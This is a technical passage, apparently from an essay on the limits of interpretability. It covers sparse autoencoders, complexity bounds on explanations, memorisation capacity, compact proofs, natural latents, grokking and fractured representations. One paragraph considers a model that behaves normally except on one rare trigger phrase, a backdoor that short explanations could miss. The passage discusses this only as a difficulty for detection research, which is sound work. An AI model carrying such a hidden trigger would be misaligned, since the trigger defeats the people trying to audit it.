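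TopK's success is surprising, because a simple readout would often misread individual inputs in this layer. The readout's typical error for a feature is about √(20/100), or 0.45, nearly half the size of an average active feature. So finding the directions and reading their values are separate problems, and either can be easy when the other is hard.

In a more realistic version, some features were active on about one input in 16 and others on only one in 300,000. TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the other types recovered 7% to 9%, mostly those of the common features. All four types explained about 71% of the variance. The total number of features and the average number active were the same as before, so TopK did worse because some features were rare.

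The low percentages overstate how much was missing from a typical input. If the recovered features were exactly the most common ones, 8% of the features would account for about 55% of all activations, and 43% would account for nearly 99%. The rest would matter mainly to someone looking for rare behaviour. Unlike the features in this test, real features are correlated, and Korznikov and colleagues expect correlation to make recovery harder.

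### Dictionaries of nearly random directions

Researchers can't compare a dictionary with the true features of a real language model, so they test it indirectly. They might check whether a short description predicts when an entry will activate, whether a single entry can detect a concept such as positive sentiment, or whether changing some entries changes one fact without disturbing others. After an edit, for example, the model should place Paris in Japan but still expect Parisians to speak French.

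Korznikov and colleagues asked how well a dictionary could do on these tests without learning its directions freely. They gave each entry a random starting direction and kept its cosine similarity to that direction at 0.8 or above throughout training. On Gemma-2-2B, these restricted autoencoders performed almost as well as ordinary ones, scoring 0.87 against the ordinary autoencoders' 0.90 for descriptions, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting concepts with one entry, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts. They explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for ordinary autoencoders.

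But entries restricted to a cosine of 0.8 with their starting directions can still change considerably during training. Each can reach a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to its starting point. Two random directions in a layer of Gemma's width typically have a cosine of only about 0.02, so the restricted entries could move much closer to real features than chance would bring them.

The stricter version, which kept its random directions completely fixed, did worse on some tests. It explained 58% of the variance and scored between 0.57 and 0.62 for editing, while fully trained autoencoders scored between 0.72 and 0.74. In one setting, it still matched a fully trained autoencoder at detecting concepts with a single entry, with a score of 0.70. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that among tens of thousands of entries, some will match a given concept by chance.

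These results weaken some of the earlier evidence from large models. Templeton and colleagues' Golden Gate Bridge entry is still useful, because anyone can check when it activates and what happens when they change it. But a high average score for a dictionary's descriptions no longer shows that the dictionary lists the model's own features. Templeton and colleagues had warned that they lacked rigorous ways to test whether their features faithfully captured the model's computations.

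Estimates of packing that rely on autoencoders are also less certain. Bereska and colleagues validated their count of effective features on toy networks with 4 features per neuron, but most of the autoencoders in Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic test failed at 32 features per dimension. Bereska and colleagues' method might still rank networks correctly at higher densities, but this needs a separate check.

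The random directions may also help explain why autoencoders trained on the same data can produce different dictionaries, as Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported in 2025. Korznikov and colleagues noticed that directions tend to stay near their starting points while the loss falls quickly and then levels off. They hypothesize that many different dictionaries can reach a similar loss with small adjustments, so autoencoders with different random starting points are unlikely to end up with the same entries.

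If very different dictionaries can detect and edit the same concepts, information about those concepts is not hard to reach. It is harder to know which dictionary entries, if any, correspond to the parts the network itself uses. Practical results have also been mixed. Korznikov and colleagues cite 2025 studies in which sparse autoencoders generalised poorly to new tasks and underperformed in applications.

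### Features that are not single directions

A sparse autoencoder may also fail because it represents each feature as a single direction. Shi and colleagues report evidence that some quantities in language models vary along curves and that some concepts span several dimensions.

Suppose a network represents the time of day as a point on a circle. The circle lies in two dimensions, so two linear readouts could recover the point exactly. An autoencoder that uses one entry at a time would have to approximate it with separate directions, such as "early morning" and "mid-afternoon". Any finite number of directions would leave some variance unexplained, about 6% on average with seven evenly spaced directions and about 0.6% with 24.

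The autoencoder would appear to find more and more specific features as its dictionary grew. With 24 entries, a researcher would count 12 features per dimension, even though the network had stored a single two-dimensional feature with no crowding. The apparent density, the splitting and the unexplained remainder would all come from using straight directions to describe a circle.

Shi and colleagues note that these examples don't show how common such features are. If they are common, counts of dictionary entries will overstate the packing ratio, and even a perfectly trained autoencoder will split simple structures into many pieces. Searching for curves or groups of dimensions might then show that large models are less crowded than they appear.

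## Whether a compressed model leaves room for a shorter explanation

Even if a decoder recovered every feature of a network correctly, someone would still have to describe what the network does with them. Premise 4 is that this description can't be much shorter than the network itself. Hendrycks and Hiscott argued this informally from the size of the weights, and part of their argument can be proved using algorithmic information theory, which studies the lengths of computer programs.

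### What the theorems prove

The Kolmogorov complexity of a function *f*, written *K*(*f*), is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) proves that if an explanation *g* has a clearly lower complexity than a model *f*, the two must give different outputs for at least one input. If they gave the same output for every input, they would be the same function, so *K*(*g*) would equal *K*(*f*), which contradicts the assumption that *g* has lower complexity.

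Rao treats an explanation as a second program that predicts the model's outputs, and counts it as interpretable if it is short enough. The theorem doesn't limit how rare disagreements between the explanation and the model can be. Suppose a model labels numbers of up to 40 digits as odd or even, and gets them all right except for one that it learned from a misprint. The explanation "it checks the last digit" is wrong for one of the 10⁴⁰ numbers. A complete explanation would have to include the exception, which takes about 133 bits.

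For other models, every short explanation is badly wrong. Rao defines a curve that covers both cases, giving the smallest error that any explanation of a given length can achieve. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to a million yes-or-no questions, and coin tosses decided the answers. Rate-distortion theory, the mathematics of compression with errors, gives the approximate curve:

| Share of answers the explanation gets right | Shortest possible explanation |
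|---|---|
| 50% | almost nothing |
| 75% | 189,000 bits |
| 90% | 531,000 bits |
| 99% | 919,000 bits |
| 100% | 1,000,000 bits |

The odd-or-even model's curve falls almost to zero after one sentence. A real network's curve probably lies somewhere between these two, but nobody can calculate it because there is no general method for computing Kolmogorov complexity. Rao also argues that explanations of smooth functions get exponentially longer as the number of inputs grows, since an explanation may have to list a value for every cell of a grid. That is true of the worst smooth functions but not all of them. For example, the average of a thousand numbers is a smooth function that can be explained in one line.

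Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, bring the quality of the model's predictions into the argument. They call an explanation completely faithful if a program can use it to calculate the probability of every output as precisely as anyone likes. For any question *x* and answer *y*, they prove that, apart from a logarithmic term and a constant,

log₂(1/*Q*(*y* | *x*)) + ℓ ≥ *C*(*y* | *x*).

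Anyone with the explanation could recalculate the model's probabilities and use them to encode the answer, as in a two-part code. If the explanation is ℓ bits long and the model gives the answer with probability *Q*, the explanation and the encoded answer together take about ℓ − log₂ *Q* bits. This total can't be less than *C*(*y* | *x*), the length of the shortest program that produces the answer from the question. If the answers are complex and the model predicts them well, the explanation therefore has to be long.

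For a single question, this is a mild requirement. A ten-digit telephone number that nobody could work out from its owner's name takes about 33 bits to specify. If the model gives the correct number a probability of 1/2, the first term is 1 bit, so the explanation needs about 32 bits, ignoring the smaller terms, and has to contain most of the number. The inequality never requires an explanation much longer than the answer, because writing out the answer is always one way to describe it.

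The required explanation becomes long when it has to cover many questions. If the model stores a million such numbers, we can treat them as the answer to one very long question, so a complete explanation needs about 32 million bits, or 4 megabytes. A complete explanation of a model has to include everything the model stores that a reader couldn't derive from the questions.

### How much a network can hold

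In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much information small transformers can store. They trained the models on random sequences of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carries 11 bits and each sequence carries 704. Because random data has no patterns, a model can shorten the data's code length only by memorising the data. The researchers counted memorised bits as the full length of the data minus its code length under the trained model.

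As the number of sequences grew, the number of memorised bits rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 per weight. One model with 6.86 million weights held about 25 million bits, equivalent to 36,000 sequences. Premise 4 is close to a theorem for these models, because a complete description of this one in far fewer than 25 million bits would also compress random data, which is impossible.

Other methods give lower figures. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate of about 2 bits per weight, which Allen-Zhu and Li obtained with artificial facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports 0.785 bits per weight for transformers that memorised random labels.

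To compare these figures with a book, we have to allow for the redundancy of English. A book of 100,000 words takes up about 4.5 million bits as a text file. Yan and colleagues achieved 0.88 bits per character on Simple English Wikipedia, and at that rate the book contains about 490,000 bits of information.

| Bits per weight | Total for 8 billion weights | The same information in 100,000-word books |
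|---|---|---|
| 0.785 | 0.8 gigabytes | 13,000 |
| 2 | 2 gigabytes | 32,000 |
| 3.6 | 3.6 gigabytes | 58,000 |
| 16 (the whole file, at 16-bit precision) | 16 gigabytes | 260,000 |

Reading 58,000 books day and night would take 47 years at 238 words a minute, the average reading speed that Suzuki and Wang use.

The capacity figures in the table are extrapolations, because the largest model in Morris and colleagues' capacity experiments had 20 million weights, 400 times fewer than 8 billion. The figures also measure how much a model can hold, and a model trained on text may hold less. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per weight, it could store only about 0.002 bits per token, so it can't have memorised most of its training text. In their experiments on text, models memorised individual samples until they ran out of capacity,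 then memorised less as they began to learn patterns that many samples shared.

### Slack in the weights

Premise 4, in its exact form, requires a model's weights to be close to the shortest description of what it does. Morris and colleagues' results suggest that they are not. Their models used about 3.5 of the 16 bits in each weight, and training at 32-bit precision raised the average only to 3.83. Engineers also shrink finished models through quantisation (storing each weight in fewer bits), pruning (removing weights or whole layers) and distillation (training a smaller model to imitate a larger one). Morris and colleagues note that language models retain much of their usefulness when quantised to fewer than 2 bits per weight.

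Even with these savings, a complete explanation of a large model would probably still be enormous. Going from 16 bits per weight to 2 shrinks a model with 8 billion weights to 2 gigabytes, which is more than 3,000 times the size of a book's text file. The smaller model is also no easier to read, and it no longer behaves exactly as the original did.

Hendrycks and Hiscott suggest that a model with a short explanation could itself have been far smaller, but they overlook running time, which Kolmogorov complexity does not measure. "Choose the move that guarantees the best result" completely explains a perfect chess player, and a program that searches every possible continuation is short, but no computer could finish the search. A network may similarly need its size to be fast, even if a short program would eventually give the same answers. The chess explanation is also of little help to a human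 reader, who couldn't use it to predict the next move. Suzuki and Wang leave limits on computing time to future work.

### Long accounts that are easy to understand

A telephone directory is long and nearly incompressible, but anyone can understand it after reading one entry. If much of a model's capacity is used to store separate facts, a complete account of the model could likewise be mostly a reference work. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites findings that the number of facts a model can store grows in proportion to its size, and an estimate by Lu and colleagues that memorising all of Wikidata, a public database of facts, would take about a trillion weights. An account of such a model would be as long as the database, but readers would need to understand only how the model looks up facts, and could consult individual entries as needed.

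Hendrycks and Hiscott's example of recognising pedestrians involves a different kind of knowledge. A classifier may combine thousands of weak cues about shape, shadow and movement, and the effect of each may depend on the others. Examining the cues one at a time would then explain little, even if each had a clear name. This is a better argument for premise 4 than the size of the weights.

Nobody knows how a large model's capacity divides between knowledge that is easy to explain, such as a famous date, and knowledge that is much harder to explain, such as a subtle rule of style. Morris and colleagues use a larger model as a reference to separate what a model has learned about its particular training samples from what it has learned about text in general. But their method counts both the date and the rule as general knowledge if the reference model also knows them.

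### Testing an explanation with a proof

For a very small model, researchers can measure how much work an explanation saves. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained 151 one-layer transformers to pick the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. The models were right 99.92% of the time on average. There are only 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible inputs, so the researchers could check them all.

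The researchers found that a model of this kind pays more attention to larger numbers and copies the number it attends to most. Raising a number by one multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4. The copying is less reliable for numbers below about 7, but this matters only when all four numbers are that small, which happens on roughly 0.01% of inputs. In this case the explanation is short, and the researchers know where it might fail.

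They then used the explanation to prove that the models are accurate. Each proof consists of a general argument and a calculation on a particular model's weights, which yields an accuracy that the model is guaranteed to reach. The researchers measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation. Of their 102 strategies, these four show the trade-off:

| Strategy | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
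|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Split the model into three paths and check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also assume the worst about numbers well below the largest | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also replace two of the paths with simpler approximations | 2 million | 61.0% |

Splitting the model into paths made the proof about 4 million times shorter and lowered the guarantee by less than 5 percentage points. Making the proof another 16 times shorter lowered the guarantee by 25 points. Across the strategies, proofs that left fewer aspects of the model unexplained tended to be shorter. Among proofs of similar length, models that fitted the explanation more closely had tighter guarantees.

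These proofs are still much longer than the models. Each model has only 8,320 weights, and the shorter proofs take about 250 times that many operations. The explanation takes two sentences, and nearly all the work goes into proving how often it is right. For premise 4, then, a model can have a brief and very accurate explanation even when proving its accuracy takes a long calculation.

### Errors with no known structure

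The main obstacle to shorter proofs was small errors that followed no pattern the researchers could describe. A model's attention depends on the product of several grids of weights. In these models, the product had one dominant direction, about 620 times stronger than the next, so the researchers could ignore the rest with little error. To save more work, they tried simplifying each grid before multiplying. Because they didn't know how the errors would combine, the proof had to allow for the worst combination. This made their bound on the total error orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the guarantee was worthless.

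This could be a much larger problem in a deep network. If each of 100 steps changes a result by 1%, independent errors typically add up to about 10%, but errors that are all in the same direction compound to 170%. A proof can use the smaller figure only if it explains why the errors aren't all in the same direction. Gross and colleagues speculate that there is often no short explanation that a person could understand. Anyone who wanted to prove something from the features of sparse autoencoders would have the same difficulty, because the autoencoders leave some of the variance in large language models unexplained.

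Gross and colleagues suggest accepting guarantees about typical cases instead of the worst case. Greenspan and colleagues hope to keep stronger guarantees by adapting renormalisation, a method from physics for describing a system at a chosen level of detail. Physicists can predict the pressure of a gas without following each molecule, because the molecules' individual movements average out. Greenspan and colleagues want interpretability tools that similarly ignore a network's fine detail and bound how much that detail could matter. They are proposing a research programme and don't claim that current networks meet the conditions physicists rely on.

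Compact proofs may also help compare explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes them as a way to grade any explanation of a model's mechanism for accuracy and simplicity, and lists later work by Wu and colleagues and by Jaburi and colleagues. The original experiments used models without the layers of ordinary neurons that make up much of a language model, so they are weak evidence about whether the method can work at the scale of a language model.

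### What a partial explanation can do

Suzuki and Wang conclude that people should give up on completely faithful explanations and explain the parts that matter for a given use. Hendrycks and Hiscott also favour incomplete explanations, as long as they describe a model's overall behaviour and not its individual components. They compare this to meteorology, which doesn't track every molecule in the atmosphere. Premise 4 is therefore a serious objection only to uses of interpretability that need a complete explanation.

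Many uses of an explanation don't require it to cover the whole model. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, mentions assessments in which the law requires decisions to be explainable. An explanation of why a bank refused a loan has to be right about that applicant, and preferably about similar ones, but not about everyone. Rao calls this a local explanation and shows that, for a given length, the best one is on average at least as accurate as the best explanation of the whole model. The list of features active on one input can also be manageable, since even the largest autoencoder for Claude 3 Sonnet activated only a tiny fraction of its features on each token.

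Amodei's other example comes from science, where AI systems predict DNA and protein sequence data well, but the patterns they find often give people no biological insight. A biologist who extracted one new regularity from such a model would have learned something, even if the rest of the model remained unexplained.

Repairing a known fault requires explaining one behaviour wherever it occurs, which can be hard. Hendrycks and Hiscott describe a 2023 project in which DeepMind researchers spent months finding a group of neurons in the 70-billion-weight Chinchilla model that seemed to perform a particular task. Those neurons performed worse when the researchers slightly changed the task's format, so other parts of the model were probably involved.

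A safety guarantee has to cover every input, but it can leave out most of the detail. The proof that guaranteed 95.3% accuracy limited how many errors the model could make, which didn't require an explanation of each one. If engineers could put a similar limit on how often a large model does something dangerous, they wouldn't need to account for every telephone number it has memorized.

Premise 4 is most troubling for someone looking for a dangerous behaviour that nobody has yet seen. If a model behaves normally unless its input contains one rare phrase, a short explanation could be right about almost every input and miss the only one that matters, as with the misprint in the odd-or-even model. The investigator can't choose in advance which part of the model to explain. Showing that the unexplained parts contain only harmless facts would be enough, but this requires some understanding of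 those parts too.

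## Why compressing a structured world could produce reusable abstractions

An account of a network would be shorter and easier to follow if the network reused the same few parts for most of its computation. Step (a) of the reply gives a reason to expect such reuse. Compressing a structured world means finding regularities that recur, and storing a recurring regularity once takes less space than storing it everywhere it appears.

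### Storing a regularity once

Suppose a zoo keeps records of 1,000 animals, with 20 yes-or-no properties for each, such as whether the animal has feathers. Recording every animal's properties separately takes 20,000 bits. Suppose also that the animals belong to 16 equally common species, and members of a species share all 20 properties. The zoo can list each species' properties once, which takes 16 × 20 = 320 bits, and then name each animal's species, which takes 4 bits per animal. The total is 4,320 bits. If each of an animal's properties has a 1% chance of differing from the species entry, noting the exceptions adds about 1,600 bits, and the total is still under 6,000.

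This is a two-part code in which the species list is the model. A lookup table of the original records could also serve as the model, and it would predict those records perfectly. But as DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, such a table is as long as the data, so it compresses nothing.

Giving a species its own entry shortens the code only if the species label predicts several properties at once. Take two equally common species that differ only in whether they have stripes. Under a merged entry, recording the stripes takes one bit per animal. Under separate entries, recording the species also takes one bit per animal, and the second entry adds 20 bits, so separating them always makes the code longer. If the species differ in five properties, a one-bit label replaces five bits of detail, and the saving of four bits per animal offsets the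 second entry after five animals. The shortest code therefore tends to use categories that help to predict many other things, which is what an abstraction is. It also draws finer distinctions as the data grow, up to the bend in the structure function, where extra detail no longer shortens the code.

All of this assumes that training favors shorter models. Log-loss doesn't count the length of the model, so something else has to limit it, such as a cap on the number of weights or a penalty on their size. DeMoss and colleagues give the capacity of a single weight as log(λ/δ), where λ is its range and δ its precision. A weight between 0 and 1 with a precision of 0.01 can hold about 6.6 bits. Weight decay reduces the range, and adding random noise to the weights during training makes the precision coarser.

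### Natural latents

John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis includes the claim that many different learners converge on the same summaries. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves a result of this kind for two agents that make the same predictions about some observations but explain them with different hidden variables, called latents.

Let *X*₁ be a photograph of a zoo animal's head, *X*₂ a photograph of its feet, and Λ Alice's latent, the animal's species. Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

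- *Mediation.* Once Alice knows the species, the head tells her nothing more about the feet: *P*(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = *P*(*X*₁ | Λ) *P*(*X*₂ | Λ).
- *Redundancy.* Either photograph is enough to identify the species: Λ = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂) for some functions *f*₁ and *f*₂.

A latent that is too coarse, such as "bird", fails mediation, because among birds a duck's bill still predicts webbed feet. One that is too detailed, such as "a duck with a scratched left foot", fails redundancy, because the scratch doesn't show in the photograph of the head. Wentworth and Lorell's own example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Any sizeable chunk of the gas is enough to measure it, and once the temperature is known, the molecules in one chunk provide almost no further information about those in a distant one.

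Their main theorem is that any latent that satisfies mediation determines any latent that satisfies redundancy. A mediating latent must contain whatever the two photographs have in common, and that includes the species, since each photograph alone fixes it. So if Alice's latent is natural, she can be sure that it is a function of any latent Bob uses that satisfies mediation. No other kind of latent gives her this guarantee, because Bob could use either the head photograph or the feet photograph as his latent, so each photograph alone must determine hers. If both agents' latents are natural, each is a function of the other.

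A natural latent is also the smallest latent that satisfies mediation, which connects the theorem to compression. Suppose a network sees the head and must predict the feet through a narrow layer. The 4 bits that identify the species are enough for this, and any message that keeps all the head's information about the feet has to include them. For this reason, Wentworth and Lorell expect systems with limited bandwidth to represent natural latents, although they offer this as an intuition, not a theorem.

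The conditions rarely hold exactly, so the theorem allows for errors, measured in bits. In one example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and notes which side came up more often, then flips it another 1,000 times. The second batch nearly always shows which side was more common in the first, leaving an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits. The theorem guarantees that someone who knows the coin's bias can also work out which side was more common, with at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty.

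Some of the assumptions are doubtful for real networks. Alice and Bob must agree on the probabilities of the observations, but a network that predicts better than people assigns some probabilities differently than they do, and the dispute is about such networks. Both agents must also have latents that account for everything the two observations share. A natural latent also may not exist. If an animal's age affects both its head and its feet but shows reliably only in the feet, the species alone does not satisfy mediation, and species and age together do not satisfy redundancy.

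The theorem also doesn't limit how hard the translation can be. If Bob's latent is the head photograph, it determines the species, but working out the species requires recognising animals. An encrypted species name would satisfy both conditions as well as a plain one, because encryption loses no information. So a natural latent can be translatable in principle without being decodable in practice. The better argument for decodability is still that a network's own later layers have to use the information.

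### From separate answers to a shared rule

In grokking, a network moves from storing separate entries to using a shared rule. The usual task is modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock, so 9 + 5 = 2. DeMoss and colleagues used a clock with 113 hours, which gives 12,769 (113²) possible sums. They trained a one-layer transformer on 20% of them and tested it on the rest. Memorising the training answers takes about 17,400 bits and doesn't help with the other sums, while the rule fits on one line and gives the answer to every sum.

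In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a network of this kind does the addition. It places each number *a* on a circle at the angle *wa*, where *w* is a multiple of 2π/113, and stores the cosine and sine of that angle. It then combines two numbers with the identity

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

and a similar one for the sine. Each possible answer *c* gets the score cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is highest when *c* is correct. With *w* = 2π/113, the correct answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.998, which is too close for comfort. The network therefore adds the scores for several values of *w*, whose near misses fall in different places. Schoolchildren don't add like this, but anyone who remembers some trigonometry can follow it.

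*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, by Lucas Prieto and colleagues, confirms that a similar network relies on these sines and cosines. When Prieto and colleagues kept only the directions that represent the sines and cosines and replaced the other dimensions, more than 90% of the total, with their average values, accuracy fell from 100% to 94%. When they removed only those directions, it fell to 3%.

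In a parallel test on geography, a small network learned to answer questions such as whether Seattle is north-west of Denver, for pairs drawn from the 1,000 largest cities in the United States. Storing a separate answer for all 499,500 pairs would take about a million bits. Storing the cities' rankings from north to south and from west to east would take about 17,000 bits and answer every question. The network learned something close to a map. It was never given coordinates, but a linear probe trained on some of the cities recovered the coordinates of the others with an *R*² of 0.98.

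Grokking raises the question of why a network would change its method when it already answers every training example correctly. In 2023, Vikrant Varma and colleagues proposed an explanation based on efficiency, meaning how strongly a circuit can favour the right answer for a given size of weights. A circuit that memorises needs larger weights for each additional example, but one that computes the rule doesn't, so with enough examples weight decay favours the rule. Liu, Zhong and Tegmark argued the same year, in *Grokking as Compression*, that the size of the weights is a poor measure of complexity. They proposed a measure based on the number of different linear maps a network applies to its inputs, which had a simpler relationship to the error on unseen data.

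DeMoss and colleagues measured a trained network's complexity by compressing it. They rounded its weights and replaced its weight matrices with simpler approximations, rejecting any version whose training loss changed by more than a set amount. They then compressed the result with bzip2, an ordinary file compressor, and searched for the settings that gave the smallest file. This file grew while the networks memorised and shrank as they began to solve new problems. Networks trained without weight decay or other regularisation stayed complex and never learned the rule.

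When DeMoss and colleagues applied bzip2 to the raw weights, the file size hardly changed during training, because random detail left over from the starting weights and the training process outweighed everything else. Weights that look random to a file compressor can therefore contain a simple rule. The measurements show that the networks became simpler, but the compressed networks were still far longer than the rule, and too long for the standard mathematical bounds to guarantee anything about their errors on new data.

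### Features that occur together

Modular addition has an exact rule, but most regularities in text are looser. For example, bandmates' names tend to appear together. Prieto and colleagues studied how a layer packs features correlated in this way.

When two features are correlated, a layer can store them as one. Suppose "Lennon" and "McCartney" always appear in the same texts. A layer can represent both words with the same vector, of length 1/√2, in a single dimension. When both are present, each word's readout gets 1/2 from its own contribution and 1/2 from the other's, so the interference between them helps produce the correct value of 1. The layer has in effect stored one feature, "the Beatles", and used it twice. If a text mentioned Lennon alone, both readouts would be 1/2.

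To test this on real text, Prieto and colleagues trained the toy model of superposition to record which of 10,000 common words appeared in passages from Wikipedia. When the model had only 200 dimensions, words with related meanings formed clusters, such as sports terms and proper names. The clusters faded with 800 dimensions, but weight decay brought them back. Weight decay penalises the total squared length of the words' directions. Keeping every word separate requires each direction to have a length of about 1, for a total of about 10,000, while relying on shared directions in a layer with 200 dimensions requires a total of only about 200.

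In a layer with 1,000 dimensions, the vectors for the twelve months formed a circle in calendar order. January occurs with December and February more often than with August, and the circle reproduces those correlations. The vector for "Christmas" pointed towards December, so a mention of December helped the network to reconstruct "Christmas". When a text named every month, the months' contributions to that reconstruction nearly cancelled out.

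Context mattered even more for "Beatles". The network could barely reconstruct the word alone, but the surrounding words improved the reconstruction in 81% of the test passages that contained it. When those words appeared without "Beatles", the ReLU and a negative bias suppressed the false reading. Most words still depended on this kind of filtering. In one network with 800 dimensions, a linear readout recovered at least half the variation for only the 522 most frequent words, while another 4,073 needed a nonlinear readout.

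This kind of packing has drawbacks for a reader, but it gives neighbouring directions related meanings, which makes a crowded layer easier to explore. The arrangement is also less arbitrary. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) reports that the patterns of overlap in small networks trained from different starting points correlated at only about 0.17 when the inputs were uncorrelated, but at 0.80 to 0.92 when all the inputs shared a correlation.

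The drawback is that unusual combinations of features become harder to read. *Structural Instability of Feature Composition* (2026) examines features learned from computer-generated pictures of simple objects. Related features, such as different colours, overlapped more than random directions would, and the paper argues that this makes combinations of features unreliable sooner. The same overlap can help on one input and hurt on another, so the angle between two directions isn't enough to judge its effect. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) therefore also accounts for how often and how strongly the two features are active together.

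### The same picture from different parts

The main evidence against step (a) comes from networks that produce the same output in very different ways. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) dispute the assumption that better performance brings better internal representations. They draw on Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. The site showed 15 pictures at a time, and when a visitor chose the most interesting ones, it produced mutated offspring from them.

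A small network draws each picture by taking a pixel's position and its distance from the centre and outputting a colour. Since position is the only thing that varies, one can also draw each neuron's activity as a picture and see how the network builds up its output.

Kumar and colleagues took the network that generates a well-known Picbreeder image of a skull and rearranged it into about 12 ordinary layers without changing what it computed. They then gave the same architecture random weights and trained it to reproduce the skull using gradient descent, the standard method, which repeatedly adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error. After 100,000 steps, the two networks' images looked identical.

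The two networks differed internally. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers and persisted, and separate neurons corresponded to the eyes, nose and mouth. Only 24 of its neurons computed a pattern that earlier layers hadn't already produced. The trained network built the two sides separately, out of many irregular patches, and they matched only at the output. Changing one weight in the bred network could open the skull's mouth or make it wink, while changing one in the trained network distorted the picture. Networks that drew a butterfly and an apple gave similar results. In the bred apple network, changing a single weight swung the stem from side to side.

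Kumar and colleagues call the trained networks' representations fractured, because they store one regularity in several disconnected pieces, and entangled, because parts that should be independent affect one another. To check whether the order was present but rotated, as in the "fromage" layer, they redrew each layer along its main directions of variation, which revealed only slightly more order. They also changed weights along random directions, and the trained skull still fell apart while the bred one changed in an orderly way. Networks with only ReLU neurons also had fractured representations.

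These results come from three pictures and very small networks. Visitors had also picked the bred pictures from a huge number of shapeless blobs, so the comparison is between a typical trained network and an exceptional bred one. Still, the two skull networks have the same code length but very different internals, as do the two four-language layers.

The trained skull network is consistent with the claim that short codes reuse their parts, because it builds each side of a symmetrical picture separately, which takes a longer description. The result does count against the further assumption that training finds the short description, but little in this experiment favoured finding it. Kumar and colleagues mention no weight decay or other pressure towards simplicity in their account of the training, and the training data included every pixel, so the network never had to predict anything it hadn't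 seen.

Kumar and colleagues think the order of learning matters most. Symmetry appeared among the skull image's ancestors long before any of them looked like a skull, so later changes built on it. They cite a 2011 experiment in which the same evolutionary algorithm, given Picbreeder images as fixed targets, produced much larger networks than Picbreeder's visitors had. This suggests that the fixed target causes more of the trouble than gradient descent does.

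They also argue that compression isn't enough to produce good parts. The shortest program for one skull doesn't need a separate control for the jaw, because the jaw never moves. This is a fair objection to step (a) when the data is a single picture. If the data included thousands of skulls with their jaws open to different degrees, a separate control for the jaw would shorten the code.

Their evidence about large models is much less direct. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three attempts but failed all three with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake. In 2025, GPT-4o could replace every second number in a list but not every second word in a sentence, and it could draw a man with an extra thumb but not an ape with one. Fractured representations might cause these failures, but the skulls show that a network's outputs reveal little about its internals.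 Kumar and colleagues did not compare the internals of two large models that behave alike.

Some of the studies they cite examined the networks' internal workings. A network trained on moves from the board game Othello tracked the board using many narrow rules, each for a few particular squares. Language models often do arithmetic with a collection of partial rules too. Anthropic's researchers found that Claude added 36 and 59 partly by combining rough values, such as "about 40 plus about 50". Representations like these may be decodable, and each rule may even be recognisable, but a full description of them will be long.

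### When training finds the shared parts

The grokking networks stopped memorising even though they had room to continue. DeMoss and colleagues' one-layer transformer has roughly 225,000 weights, judging by its layer sizes. Even at 0.785 bits per weight, the capacity that *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* reports for memorised random labels, it could store the answers to all 12,769 sums twice over. The pressure to find the rule came from its training. According to Kumar and colleagues, Nanda's group likewise found that grokking depends on the exact amounts of weight decay and data.

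Morris and colleagues' figures imply that large language models, by contrast, can't memorise most of their training text. When something takes up a lot of room and recurs often, such as the grammar of English or the contents of a famous book, the models are under strong pressure to store it only once.

The pressure to share is much weaker for small procedures. If a model with 8 billion weights learned ten separate ways to add, each the size of the whole grokking network, they would take up about 0.03% of its weights. Sharing one procedure would therefore save almost nothing, and the model might never merge copies learned from different kinds of text. Kumar and colleagues suggest that this happens when a model is trained on arithmetic and calculus at the same time and develops separate shortcuts for the arithmetic inside calculus. Such duplicates would do little harm to the model's predictions,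 but a researcher who found one might mistake it for the model's only method.

Gradient training is therefore most likely to find the short, modular solution when storing entries separately takes a lot of space and the parts appear in many combinations in the data. It is least likely to find it for subjects that appear in only a few texts, where a handful of special cases takes less space than a general rule. Kumar and colleagues expect fracture to be worst in these subjects, at the edges of human knowledge.

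They also propose a test that trains one network to draw two skulls, then four, eight and eventually a vast number. If the network began to use shared parts for the two sides of the face once it had enough skulls, the fracturing would seem to come from too little data. If the representation stayed fractured while the error kept falling, more data would not fix it.

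## Whether different networks, and people, arrive at the same concepts

The bred and trained skull networks built the same picture out of different parts, so two networks can behave alike without sharing concepts. Step (b) of the reply is that different learners still tend to find the same abstractions, and step (c) is that people recognise them. The natural latents theorem gives conditions under which one learner could translate another's concepts into its own, but only measurements can show how alike real networks are.

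### Comparing two networks

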